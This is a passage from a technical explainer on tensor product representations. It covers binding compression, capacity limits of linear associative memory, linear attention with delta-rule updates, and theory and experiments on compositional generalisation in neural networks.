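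Roles of 200 numbers and fillers of 150 were enough to rebuild trees of up to about 150 nodes with an error below 1%, counting missing, spurious and mislabelled nodes. Exact unbinding would have required about 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ numbers instead of 30,000, but that comparison exaggerates the saving because exact unbinding reserves space for every conceivable position. Listing the fillers of 150 nodes takes 22,500 numbers, plus a record of where each one belongs. The tensor product's advantage over a list is that a network can process the whole tree in parallel.

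The ratio of bindings to role dimensions was between 0.69 and 1 for trees, lower than for sentences. The decoder has to identify which positions are empty as well as what the others hold, and one error can lead it to decode a branch that does not exist. When the decoder was given the locations where branches ended in a preliminary test, the ratio returned to about 2.

Hashing gives neighbouring positions unrelated roles, which keeps interference low but removes any similarity that a network could exploit. Once there are more positions than role dimensions, it also prevents any single matrix from moving a whole subtree up a level, which a matrix could do in Smolensky's original scheme.

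### Compressing the outer product

Even with short roles, an outer product is much larger than the filler it holds. Vector symbolic architectures are schemes that bind vectors by some kind of multiplication and combine them by addition. The tensor product is one of these schemes, but most of the others compress each binding to the length of a single filler.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, bind with circular convolution, which sums the cells of the outer product along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" in the earlier example, without the verb, was [[1, 3], [2, −1]]. One diagonal sums to 1 − 1 = 0 and the other to 3 + 2 = 5, so the compressed sentence is (0, 5). "Dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 0), so word order still matters. Querying (0, 5) for the subject returns (0, 5). This is the sum of *cats*, (1, 2), and a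 noise vector, (−1, 3), which is *dogs* with its numbers swapped and therefore has the same length as *dogs*.

Ross Gayler's scheme multiplies each number in the filler by the number in the same position in the role, which keeps only the main diagonal of the outer product. If every number in the role is 1 or −1, multiplying by the role again undoes the binding. Pentti Kanerva's binary codes combine two strings of bits with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. Writing 1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1 turns XOR into ordinary multiplication, so Kanerva's binding is Gayler's in another notation. Kanerva combines several bindings by setting each bit to the value it has in most of them.

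All these operations are commutative, so on their own they give the left child of a right child the same nested role as the right child of a left child. The usual remedy is to shuffle one vector before binding. Chuma and colleagues shift its bits before applying XOR, and emphasise that each binding is then exactly reversible. However, a fixed number of bits can still distinguish only a fixed number of structures, and they list collisions between blocks of memory as the limit on recursion in their system.

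*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) calls the tensor product the most general of the methods developed in the 1990s for encoding symbolic structures as vectors. Plate's and Gayler's schemes are both cases of what McCoy and colleagues later named a linearly transformed TPR, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. For Plate's scheme, W contains only zeros and ones and adds up the diagonals of the tensor product. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) also describes circular convolution as a projection of the outer product. For Gayler's scheme, W picks out the main diagonal. Kanerva's vote is not linear, so his codes fit the formula only if we ignore the final rounding of each number.

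A matrix W that maps a million numbers to a thousand must send many different structures to the same vector. A network whose vectors fit a linearly transformed TPR may therefore be using a compressed code, and the fit alone does not show that the network can distinguish all its bindings.

### What compression costs

Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, worked out how much compression reduces accuracy. They considered every scheme in which each number in the result is a weighted sum of products of a filler number and a role number, a class that includes outer products and circular convolution. For random vectors of N numbers, with n pairs stored in a memory of M numbers, the squared error relative to the filler is at least nN/M, give or take a constant that does not depend on n. The bound assumes a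 mild technical condition and that unbinding returns the filler at its original strength on average.

The fillers contain nN numbers in total, and the memory has room for M. For a full outer product, M is N², so the bound becomes n/N, in line with the interference between random roles. Fifty pairs of 1,000-number vectors put 50,000 numbers into a memory of a million, and the error is again about 0.22 times the length of a filler. Circular convolution puts the same 50,000 numbers into a memory of 1,000, which raises the squared error to about 50 and the error to about seven times the length of a filler.

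Clean-up can still correct many of these readings. By Hiratani and Sompolinsky's formula, a search through 5,000 words would fail about a quarter of the time with 50 pairs and almost never with ten. Plate had already shown that his scheme's capacity grows in proportion to the vector's length.

Hiratani and Sompolinsky also searched for the best way to compress, and found that a binding based on octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, worked best with few pairs. For three pairs its squared error is 2.25, compared with about 3 for circular convolution and 5 for a scheme that adds role and filler. The octonions' advantage is a constant, so it becomes negligible as the number of pairs grows. With many pairs and a memory much smaller than the full outer product, even random weights do about as well as any scheme in the class, and the size of the memory matters much more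 than the choice of multiplication.

### Carving out subspaces

Pence and colleagues tried to reduce the size of the representation in a different way, with a method called *orthogonal subspace carving*. A filler consists of several short vectors, and each context, such as "subject of sentence 5", has a few orthogonal directions of its own. Binding removes the part of each short vector that lies along those directions, rescales what is left and takes the outer product of the results. Two vectors of 200 numbers each produce a memory of 40,000 numbers. Exact unbinding is impossible because the carving discards information. To find a context's filler, the system binds every filler in the vocabulary to that context and picks the one whose result best matches the memory.

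With 1,000 bindings, the carving method retrieved the right filler 99.77% of the time. The best of 14 compressed schemes, using vectors of 4,096 numbers, retrieved it 13.18% of the time and needed about nine times as much storage in total. The carving method needed less storage overall because each filler in its vocabulary took 400 numbers instead of 4,096, but its memory was nearly ten times larger. When Pence and colleagues gave both kinds of scheme memories of equal size, the best compressed scheme had slightly more capacity.

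Pence and colleagues also compared carving with the plain tensor product. To store 10,000 bindings with 99% accuracy, the tensor product needed vectors of 649 numbers and carving needed triples of 76-number vectors. The resulting memories were similar in size, at about 421,000 and 439,000 numbers, but carving used 2.55 times less storage overall, again because its fillers were shorter. This saving matters if a system has to store its vocabulary. If the fillers are random, a program could regenerate them from a hash, as Pence and colleagues do for their contexts, and carving would then save only computing time.

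### The ceiling for any matrix

All the memories so far are sums of bindings. A better way of filling the matrix could store more, and two groups have recently established how much more. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a d × d matrix that must map each of n random keys (roles) to its own random value (filler). The matrix succeeds if clean-up by largest dot product picks the right value for every key. They proved that, for large d, some matrix succeeds when d² is above 2n log n (natural log), and no matrix does when d² is below it.

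The logarithm appears because the right value must score higher than every wrong one. Each wrong value has a score of typical size √n/d, and the highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times larger. Setting that equal to 1, the score of the right value, gives the minimum d². In a plain sum of outer products the right scores fluctuate too, so the lowest right score has to exceed the highest wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues proved that a plain sum works when d² is above 8n log n, four times the minimum. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives the same minimum from a simplified model and explains that the best matrix does better than the sum by raising each right score just above the highest wrong score.

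For d = 1,000, these formulas give about 46,000 pairs for the best matrix and 13,000 for a plain sum. The formulas are approximate at this size, and Giorlandino and colleagues' simulated memories held more than the theory predicted. Both numbers are far above the 1,000 pairs that orthogonal roles can store exactly, because clean-up only has to identify a value from a list, whereas exact unbinding recovers any vector.

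Barnfield and colleagues also considered a looser standard, in which the right value only has to rank within some top fraction of the list. The logarithm then disappears, and the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d². This standard may be more relevant inside a large network, where later layers can narrow down a rough answer.

### Linear attention

Some language models use the same kind of memory. In a transformer, the design most language models use, each word produces a key, a value and a query. Standard attention compares the current query with the key of every earlier word, converts the dot products into weights with an exponential function, and returns the weighted average of the values. It must store every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text.

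Linear attention drops the exponential, usually after applying a simpler function to the keys and queries. Ignoring a normalising factor, the output for a query q is then v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …, which equals (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …)q. The sum in brackets is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying it by the query unbinds a value. The model can add each new word's value-key product to one matrix and doesn't have to store the separate vectors. But once there are more keys than dimensions, the keys cannot all be orthogonal, so retrieving one value also retrieves parts of others.

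Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out this limit in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) and proposed a corrective update. Before storing a new pair, the model reads what the memory S already returns for the key k. It then stores only the difference between that result and the new value v:

S + β(v − Sk) ⊗ k

The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the updated memory returns exactly v for that key.

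Suppose the memory holds *cats* under the subject role (1, 0), and the next pair is *dogs* under the overlapping object role (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the object role gives (0.6, 1.2), the intrusion from *cats*. Subtracting this from *dogs*, (3, −1), leaves (2.4, −2.2), and binding that to the object role changes the memory to [[2.44, 1.92], [0.68, −1.76]]. A query for the object now returns exactly (3, −1), but a query for the subject returns (2.44, 0.68) instead of (1, 2), an error of length 1.95, slightly more than the 1.90 of the plain sum. The update stores the newest pair accurately but makes older ones less accurate. Repeated passes over both pairs would eliminate both errors, but a language model normally makes a single pass through its text.

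The greater benefit is replacing outdated information. If an apple in a story moves from the office to the kitchen but its key stays the same, a plain sum returns a mixture of the two places. The corrective update removes the office from memory when it stores the kitchen.

At first this method was slow to train, because each update depends on the result of the previous one. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rearranged the calculation so that hardware could process many words at once. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added a factor that shrinks the whole matrix before each update, so the model can clear old information quickly. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next adopted this version, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear gave each dimension of the key its own rate of forgetting.

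Barnfield and colleagues' ceiling assumes random keys and values, but it applies to every matrix, so none of these updates can exceed it. For keys and values of 128 numbers, a common size in language models, the ceiling is on the order of a thousand pairs per matrix. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use standard attention in one layer out of four, and those layers store every key and value separately.

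## What theory says about overlap and transfer to new inputs

A network that can store and recover every binding may still respond wrongly to bindings that were missing from its training. How far learning about one binding carries over to another depends on how much the two overlap. For fillers f and g in roles r and q, the overlap is the product given earlier:

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ q) = (f · g) × (r · q)

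### Readouts that start from zero

A linear readout has one weight for each number in the matrix it reads. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. If the weights start at zero, each change adds a multiple of some training matrix, so the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training matrices. The score for a new matrix is then a weighted sum of its dot products with the training matrices and depends on nothing else about the new matrix.

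With the earlier vectors for *cats*, (1, 2), and *dogs*, (3, −1), and the subject role (1, 0), dogs-as-subject is [[3, 0], [−1, 0]] and cats-as-subject is [[1, 0], [2, 0]]. If a readout starts with zero weights and is trained by gradient descent to give 1 for dogs-as-subject and 0 for cats-as-subject, its weights become [[2/7, 0], [−1/7, 0]]. The right-hand column stays at zero because both training matrices have only zeros there. If the object role is (0, 1), dogs-as-object is [[0, 3], [0, −1]] and cats-as-object is [[0, 1], [0, 2]]. The readout gives 0 for both because their nonzero entries are all in the right-hand column.

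If the object role is (0.6, 0.8), dogs-as-object is [[1.8, 2.4], [−0.6, −0.8]] and scores 0.6. When roles have length 1, a readout trained only on subjects scores a word as object at its score as subject multiplied by the dot product of the two roles. If only the sign of the score matters, the readout transfers fully when the dot product is positive and reverses every answer when it is negative.

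This readout gives "cats chase dogs" a score of 0.6, although the subject is *cats*. This is the same 0.6 that appeared earlier as the intrusion of one role into another. The score helps detect whether the sentence mentions dogs, but it is misleading about whether dogs are doing the chasing. Transfer and intrusion are equal because both come from the component that the two roles share. Two roles with a dot product of 0.6 have the same geometry as (0.77, 0.63, 0) and (0.77, 0, 0.63). With those roles, all the transfer comes through the first column of the sentence's matrix, which is 0.77 times (*cats* + *dogs*), the plain sum that ignores order. The other two columns store the subject and object separately.

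Training on whole sentences can remove this transfer. If the training set pairs every subject with every object and the correct answer depends only on the subject, a readout that fits the data perfectly must give each subject the same score whatever the object. It must therefore score all objects equally, however much the roles overlap.

A network can avoid the problem by unbinding first. It multiplies the matrix by the key for a role and passes the recovered filler to a single classifier that serves every role. A classifier that learned the weights (2/7, −1/7) from subjects gives *dogs* a score of 1 in any role, so what it learned transfers completely. Orthogonal roles help in this design because any intrusion reaches the classifier. If the roles overlap by 0.6 and serve as their own keys, the object of "dogs chase cats" gets a score of 0.6 instead of 0.

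This design assumes that the network can already unbind words from positions where they never appeared during training. A key that multiplies every row of the matrix in the same way will do this, because if it works for one filler, it works for all of them. An unconstrained layer of weights may learn to unbind only the fillers that appeared in that position. Experiments can test which of these a network has learned by keeping a word or shape out of one position during training.

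### What a sum of learned values can do

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what kernel models can achieve in general. These models pass the input through a fixed transformation and train only a linear readout, whose weights start at zero. As in the example above, their predictions depend on the inputs only through dot products. Very wide neural networks, and networks with large initial weights, learn approximately this way.

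The theory covers inputs whose dot product depends only on how many components they share. A tensor product representation meets this condition if its fillers are orthogonal to one another, its roles are too, and all of them have length 1. Each component then corresponds to a whole binding, such as dogs-as-object. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "cats chase mice" share two bindings, so their representations have a dot product of 2.

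Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that such a model's output is always a sum of learned values, with one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. For a training input with two components, a and b, the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b). The last term lets the model memorise any answer. A new pair has no such term, so its output is f₁(a) + f₂(b). A component that never occurred in training contributes nothing, just as nothing transfers between orthogonal roles.

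The restriction also holds when the input passes through hidden layers with random weights. In the limit of infinite width, the dot product of two transformed inputs still depends only on how many components the inputs share. The extra layers let the model fit any training set, but its outputs for new inputs are still sums.

Ranking fits this form, because a model can give each item a value and subtract one from the other. A model trained on "A beats B" and "B beats C" can then also rank A above C. The form fails when the task is to judge whether two items belong to the same hidden group. Suppose A, B and C are in one group and D, E and F in another, and pairs should score above zero if they match and below zero if they don't. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the scores of AC and DF add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and so do the scores of AF and DC. The first sum should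 be positive and the second negative, so no choice of values can work. The same dependence appeared in Smolensky's two-letter strings, where a linear memory's responses to three strings fixed its response to the fourth.

When inputs have more components, the model can also add up values for combinations of components. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a cue determines which of two features decides the answer. Adding one value for each cue-feature combination can solve this task for new pairs of features, as long as each feature has occurred with each cue. The value is the answer that the feature gives if the cue makes it relevant, and zero otherwise.

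A model may still learn the wrong sum when a correct one exists. In the simplest example, symbols stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the model learns to add them from the pairs that contain a 0. Its representation gives each symbol 40% of the total strength and the pair as a whole 20%. The symbol for 3 occurs in first position in only one training pair, (3, 0), so training has to divide the credit for the answer between the symbol and the pair. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which splits the credit in proportion to strength and gives the symbol two thirds. Only the symbols' shares carry over to a new pair, so in 3 + 3 each 3 contributes 2 and the model answers 4.

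Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak and derive its size for a family of such tasks. The model's answers to new pairs are the correct answers multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of each component and p is the number of symbols that the training set pairs with every other symbol. With S = 0.4, raising p from one to three raises m from 0.67 to 0.86. It makes no difference whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range of the training examples. An orthogonal tensor product has no part specific to the pair, so S is 0.5 and m is 1, with no leak.

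Nonlinear layers add a part specific to the combination, and this part grows with depth. In the limit of infinitely many random layers with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, only the part specific to the full combination remains, and the model becomes a look-up table. The story facts described earlier, such as chase ⊗ cats ⊗ dogs, are already at this extreme if the symbols are orthogonal. Two facts that differ in a single argument then have a dot product of zero, so a direct linear readout learns nothing about one from the other.

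A second failure comes from misleading regularities in the training data. In the hardest version of the cue task, the training set omitted every input whose first feature was in category 2 and whose second was in category 1. The cue alone then predicted the right answer for two thirds of the training inputs and the wrong answer for every omitted input. Models got either all or none of the omitted inputs right. The successful models represented pairs of components strongly relative to single components. The others used the cue as a shortcut and memorised the exceptions.

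Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained image networks, whose internal representations can change, on pictures assembled from handwritten digits or small photographs. The networks' answers to new sums were again too small by a roughly constant factor. In convolutional networks, moving the digits further apart made the representation less specific to the pair and brought the answers closer to the correct size. A larger training set had a similar effect. On the hardest cue task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory therefore predicts the direction of errors in networks it does not strictly cover, but does not bound their size. It also does not rule out such networks learning matching, because they could develop a representation in which the relation itself is a feature.

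### When generalisation requires orthogonality

The kernel theory describes what a given representation can generalise to. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assume that a model generalises to new combinations and ask what its representation must be like.

They consider an encoder that turns each image into a vector, and linear readouts that report concepts such as colour, shape and size. Only the readouts learn, from some of the possible combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three conditions for compositional generalisation:

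- *Divisibility*: for every combination of concept values, some vector exists that the readouts would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: the readouts give the same probabilities for every image, whichever permitted training set they learned from.

The theorem covers k two-valued concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in classification. It allows two rules for choosing training sets. The first permits any set containing one more than half of the 2ᵏ combinations. The second permits sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively.

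Under these assumptions, the vectors must be additive, meaning each is the sum of one vector per concept value. The change from switching one concept must also be orthogonal to the change from switching any other.

The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear boundary can separate two classes, long training on this loss brings the readout to the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the classes at their closest. In a training set of k + 1 combinations, one value of each concept has only a single example, which must lie on the edge of the margin. Every combination is the single example in some permitted set, and stability means that all the sets produce the same boundary, so every combination lies on the edge of the margin. Switching the other concepts therefore cannot change a readout's score. Uselis and colleagues use this to show that the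 shortest line between the two classes always joins two combinations that differ only in the concept concerned. Switching a concept must then add the same vector every time, so the representation is additive. That vector is parallel to the readout's weights, and switching another concept leaves the score unchanged, so the two changes are orthogonal.

The theorem has a direct consequence for overlapping roles. Suppose the subject and object can each be *cats* or *dogs*, and we train a readout to detect whether the subject is *dogs*. Replacing *cats* with *dogs* always adds the same filler difference, bound to that word's role, so if we place "cats chase cats" at (0, 0), the role vectors determine the positions of the other sentences. With (1, 0) as the subject role and (0.6, 0.8) as the object role, "dogs chase cats" is at (1, 0), "cats chase dogs" at (0.6, 0.8) and "dogs chase dogs" at (1.6,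 0.8).

If the readout is trained on every sentence except "cats chase dogs", the boundary with the widest margin lies where the first number is 0.5. "Cats chase dogs" has 0.6, so the readout wrongly reports that its subject is *dogs*. Every training sentence with *dogs* as the object also had *dogs* as the subject, so no training example corrected for the overlap between the roles. If the object role were (0, 1), the first number would be 0 and the answer would be right. The overlap causes this error even though both words appeared in both roles during training. Only their combination was new, which is the mildest degree of novelty.

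Overlap does not always prevent transfer to new inputs. If "dogs chase dogs" is the missing sentence instead, the readout's weights are proportional to (1, −0.75), the exact unbinding vector from the earlier example, and the readout gives the right answer for the new sentence. With an overlap of 0.4, all four possible training sets produce correct answers, but the boundary depends on which set is used. This satisfies transferability but violates stability. The requirement of *exact* orthogonality therefore depends on stability, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation.

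They also prove the converse, that if a representation is additive and orthogonal across concepts, gradient descent satisfies all three conditions. For any given concept, the combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in that concept, so a training set with one more than half the combinations must contain both members of at least one pair. That pair is enough to determine the right boundary. As with storage, orthogonality lets a simple procedure work, but a more elaborate one may work without it. Additivity alone can be enough if another method recovers the vector for each concept value and builds the readouts from those vectors.

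The number of dimensions, d, must be at least the number of concepts, k. Each two-valued concept needs a boundary, and together the boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three concepts. The bound does not depend on how many values each concept has, because a concept's values can lie at different points along one direction. Six concepts with ten values each could fit into six dimensions, but they would need at least 55 dimensions if each readout had to give one fixed score for a match and another for any mismatch.

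Without stability, perfect classification does not even imply additivity. Uselis and colleagues construct representations in which linear readouts classify every combination correctly, but a sum of concept vectors explains as little as 32% of the variance. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts are retrained, whereas real encoders are usually trained once, on a single dataset.

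#### How close trained image models come

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in three families of image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images to captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images systematically varied properties such as shape, position, size and background. A sum of concept vectors explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance in the trained encoders' embeddings, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an encoder with random weights. Changes in different concepts had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder. Changes within one concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55.

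The trained encoders are clearly closer to the predicted structure than the random one, but the variance figures are modest. In one of Uselis and colleagues' illustrations of their measure, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts still scores 0.56. Across all three main image sets, encoders with more additive embeddings also had more accurate readouts for unseen combinations. This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation across models, and a generally better encoder could have both qualities for other reasons.

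The theorem describes each image by a single list of concept values. As Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, such a list cannot record which attribute belongs to which object. An additive code could satisfy all three conditions for single-object images and still lead to the superposition catastrophe when an image contains several objects.

### The cost of similarity

The theorem requires orthogonality only between concepts and places no restriction on values of the same concept, such as red and orange. Overlap between these values can be useful. If red berries are poisonous, it is sensible to be wary of orange ones, and a network will generalise this way if its vectors for the two colours are similar. However, similar vectors are easier to confuse.

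Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, calculate this trade-off for a simple system that treats two stimuli as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other and detects no similarity beyond it. Let b be the share of all stimuli that lie within this distance of a given one. In a similarity test, the system receives two items and a probe, all chosen at random, and must pick the item closer to the probe. In an identification test, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the system must pick that item.

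The formulas follow from counting cases. In the similarity test, exactly one item is within range with probability 2b(1 − b), and the system then answers correctly. Otherwise both items are within range or neither is, and the system guesses, so its overall chance of success is 1/2 + b − b². In the identification test, the matching item is always within range. With probability b the other item is too, and the system guesses, so its overall chance of success is 1 − b/2.

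| Share of stimuli within range, b | Similarity test | Identification test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With no overlap, identification is perfect and similarity judgements are at chance. More overlap improves similarity judgements but worsens identification until b reaches 0.5, after which both get worse. The formulas assume that stimuli are evenly spread. When they are unevenly spread, similarity judgements are less accurate.

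Identification becomes much harder with more items, because more of them fall within range of the probe. For n items, the chance of success is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb), which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large. At b = 0.5, the chance falls from 0.75 with two items to 0.47 with four and 0.25 with eight. At b = 0.1, it is still 0.65 with ten items.

Nurisso and colleagues call the trade-off universal because it does not depend on what the stimuli are, though it does depend on how similarity declines with distance. They also solve the case in which similarity declines steadily to zero around a circle. At b = 0.5, that system succeeds on about 80% of similarity tests and 85% of identification tests, better on both than the system with a sharp cut-off. If similarity declined exponentially and the system could compare even the smallest values exactly, a steep enough decline would make performance on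 both tests nearly perfect, so the trade-off comes from overlap combined with limited precision.

A small network that had to represent 50 stimuli in ten dimensions reproduced the pattern. When Nurisso and colleagues trained it to reconstruct its input, the vectors became nearly orthogonal and only identification improved. When they trained it on similarity judgements, both abilities improved at first. Once the network reached the predicted limit, improving one made the other worse. When they fine-tuned an image network on photographs of birds, giving more weight to evolutionary relatedness made it worse at telling species apart. Small language models were less reliable at judging which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was far from both birth dates. This is consistent with limited precision, but the test measured only one side of the trade-off.

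In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues had earlier proposed that this tension explains why people can keep only a few items in mind at once. They call this limit the curse of generalisation. The title refers to George Miller, whose 1956 article on the "magical number seven" noted similar limits in very different tasks and suspected a coincidence. In a typical test of this limit, people see several coloured squares and then judge whether the one at a given location has changed colour. Performance drops sharply beyond four or five squares.

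They compare ways of giving 1,000 items a code of 1,000 bits each. If the codes have no structure and are as far apart as possible, any two differ in at least 991 bits. If each item combines two independent features, items that share a feature can differ in only about 495. If the items lie along a single scale and similar items have similar codes, neighbours differ in one bit, so noise that flips that bit turns one into the other. By this measure, giving similar codes to similar values of a feature reduces resistance to noise far more than reusing features across items does.

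Frankland and colleagues then simulated items with two features, each with 256 possible values. Codes for similar values of a feature overlapped, while the two features were orthogonal to each other. Each item's features were bound into one code, which specified which features belonged together. Even so, the overlap that gave the best similarity judgements severely limited how many items the system could distinguish. Binding settles which colour goes with which location, but it does not help a system that cannot tell red from orange. As further remedies, Frankland and colleagues suggest learning dedicated conjunctive codes for familiar items and processing items one at a time.

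*No Coincidence, George* also offers the trade-off as a possible explanation for the performance of modern machine learning systems that generalise about as well as people. Some errors in vision-language models do increase when objects share features. But Nurisso and colleagues state that their formulas apply only to representations without compositional structure. We therefore cannot tell from these formulas whether a network with separate roles would suffer the same collapse.

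### Orthogonal to what?

These results concern different vectors, so they don't conflict over whether overlap is good or bad. In a tensor product, a role corresponds to one of Uselis and colleagues' concepts, and its possible fillers are the concept's values. Replacing *cats* with *dogs* changes the representation by (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject when the word is the subject, and by (dogs − cats) ⊗ object when it is the object. By the formula at the start of this section, the dot product of these changes is the squared length of dogs − cats multiplied by the dot product of the roles, so the changes are orthogonal only if the roles are.

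That conclusion holds for roles that can have the same fillers. If one role holds only colours and another only shapes, and differences between colours are orthogonal to differences between shapes, then changing the colour and changing the shape alter the representation in orthogonal directions, whatever the role vectors are. A network could therefore use fewer dimensions by letting roles overlap when they take different kinds of filler, as the verb and subject do. It would still keep the subject and object roles orthogonal, because they can have the same fillers.

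The trade-off in *Bound by semanticity* concerns overlap between fillers, and its severity depends on how a system retrieves items. In the identification test, the probe is one of the overlapping vectors, so it matches several stored items. A query for the subject of a sentence uses a role vector instead. If the roles are orthogonal, the query returns only the subject's filler, however many similar words the sentence contains. Similar fillers can still cause mistakes when the system identifies the retrieved filler, but the other words in the sentence do not make those mistakes more likely.

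With orthogonal roles, learning can still transfer to a new binding from similar words in the same role. Suppose that *dogs* and *wolves* have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and that a linear readout has been trained on wolves-as-object but never on dogs-as-object. The dot product of the two bindings is 0.8 (for the words) × 1 (for the shared role), so 80% of the score for wolves-as-object carries over to dogs-as-object, while nothing carries over from dogs-as-subject. If no similar word has ever been an object, a direct linear readout has no learned score to transfer, and success depends on whether the network has learned to unbind the object and pass it to a classifier that the roles share.

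## Experiments with networks that have tensor products built in

Designers can build binding and unbinding operations into a network instead of relying on training to produce them. Any filler can then go into any role, but in most designs the network must still learn the vectors it binds. Several of these networks generalise far better than standard ones on small test problems. They often also have extra parameters or receive parse trees, so a higher score does not by itself show that orthogonal roles helped.

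### Roles learned from stories

*Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) introduced TPR-RNN, a network that reads a short story one sentence at a time and then answers a question about it. The network stores each fact as a tensor product of two entities and a relation. For example, it stores "Mary went to the kitchen" as Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen, where Mary ⊗ is-at acts as a compound role and kitchen as its filler.

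All these vectors come from training, which does not force any of them to be orthogonal. The network multiplies each word's vector, element by element, by a learned vector for the word's position, and adds up the results to get a sentence vector. Small networks then turn the sentence vector into two entity vectors and three relation vectors.

When Mary moves to the garden, a *write* operation replaces her old place with the new one, using a corrective update like the one later used in linear attention. A *move* operation keeps the old place under a different relation. A *backlink* operation stores the fact in reverse, so that "John is left of Mary" also records where Mary is relative to John. To answer a question, the network unbinds up to three times, using each result as the starting entity for the next step.

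Schlag and Schmidhuber tested TPR-RNN on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about simple stories. When they trained it on all 20 at once, its average error was 1.3%, compared with 6.4% for the best of three earlier memory networks. The comparison is not well matched, because TPR-RNN receives whole sentences, whereas one of its main alternatives, the Differentiable Neural Computer, has to learn which words belong together.

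The memory operations accounted for part of the result. In separate runs on each task, a version that could only write failed on eight of the 20 tasks, where failure means an error above 5%. Adding *backlink* reduced the failures to one, and adding *move* reduced them to four.

The learned vectors were partly orthogonal. In stories about people carrying objects between rooms, the vectors for the first entity formed four nearly orthogonal groups, one for each person. These vectors had 15 dimensions, more than enough for four orthogonal groups. The vectors for the second entity formed only two groups, one for the kitchen and bathroom and the other for the garden and hallway. Training can therefore separate roles without an explicit constraint. However, Schlag and Schmidhuber did not train a version with overlapping roles, so the separation may be a by-product of the network's success and not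 its cause.

They also added five new names to eight of the tasks. One name appeared in training stories for all eight tasks and another, Logan, for only one. The network remained accurate when tested on a name in a task where that name had never appeared in training, and it did better than an earlier memory network. Some of these tests involve new bindings because the task requires a relation that the name never had in training, but several tasks share relations, such as being in a room, so other tests involve only new combinations.

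### When the network splits its input badly

An outer product binds whatever vectors it receives, so a network can fail on a new binding because it supplies the wrong vectors. Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, designed a memory test to expose this problem. The network receives a list of word pairs and must then recall the second word of a pair when given the first. In training, first words from group X1 always occur with second words from Y1, and first words from X2 mostly or always with second words from Y2. The test pairs first words from X1 with second words from Y2, all of which appeared in training but never in these pairs.

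Each input is the two word vectors placed end to end, so the ideal solution is to use the first half as the role and the second half as the filler. Fast Weight Memory, a later relative of TPR-RNN that reads one word at a time, did not reliably learn to do this. In the hardest version, with 100 pairs to remember, its average accuracy over ten runs was 45%, with a standard deviation of 31.5 percentage points.

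Fast Weight Memory binds each filler to two role vectors of 32 numbers each. Their product has 1,024 numbers, more than enough for 100 orthogonal compound roles. The failure came from the vectors that the network produced, not from a lack of room. Park and colleagues measured these vectors and found that the roles for different words overlapped, and that the key for recalling a word was often unlike the role under which the network had stored it.

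A mismatched key causes errors even if the roles are orthogonal. In the earlier example, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" was [[1, 3], [2, −1]], with (1, 0) as the subject role and (0, 1) as the object role. If the network uses the key (0.6, 0.8) to retrieve the subject, it gets (3, 0.4), which is closer to *dogs*, (3, −1), than to *cats*, (1, 2).

McCoy and colleagues suggest a general reason for such failures: a network may form compositional vectors only for the filler-role pairs in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, in which *king* − *man* + *woman* is approximately *queen*. If the training text had omitted "queen", training would not have given the word the right vector and the equation would fail. Similarly, when X1 words appear only with Y1 words, little in the training pushes the network to keep its role vectors independent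 of the second word.

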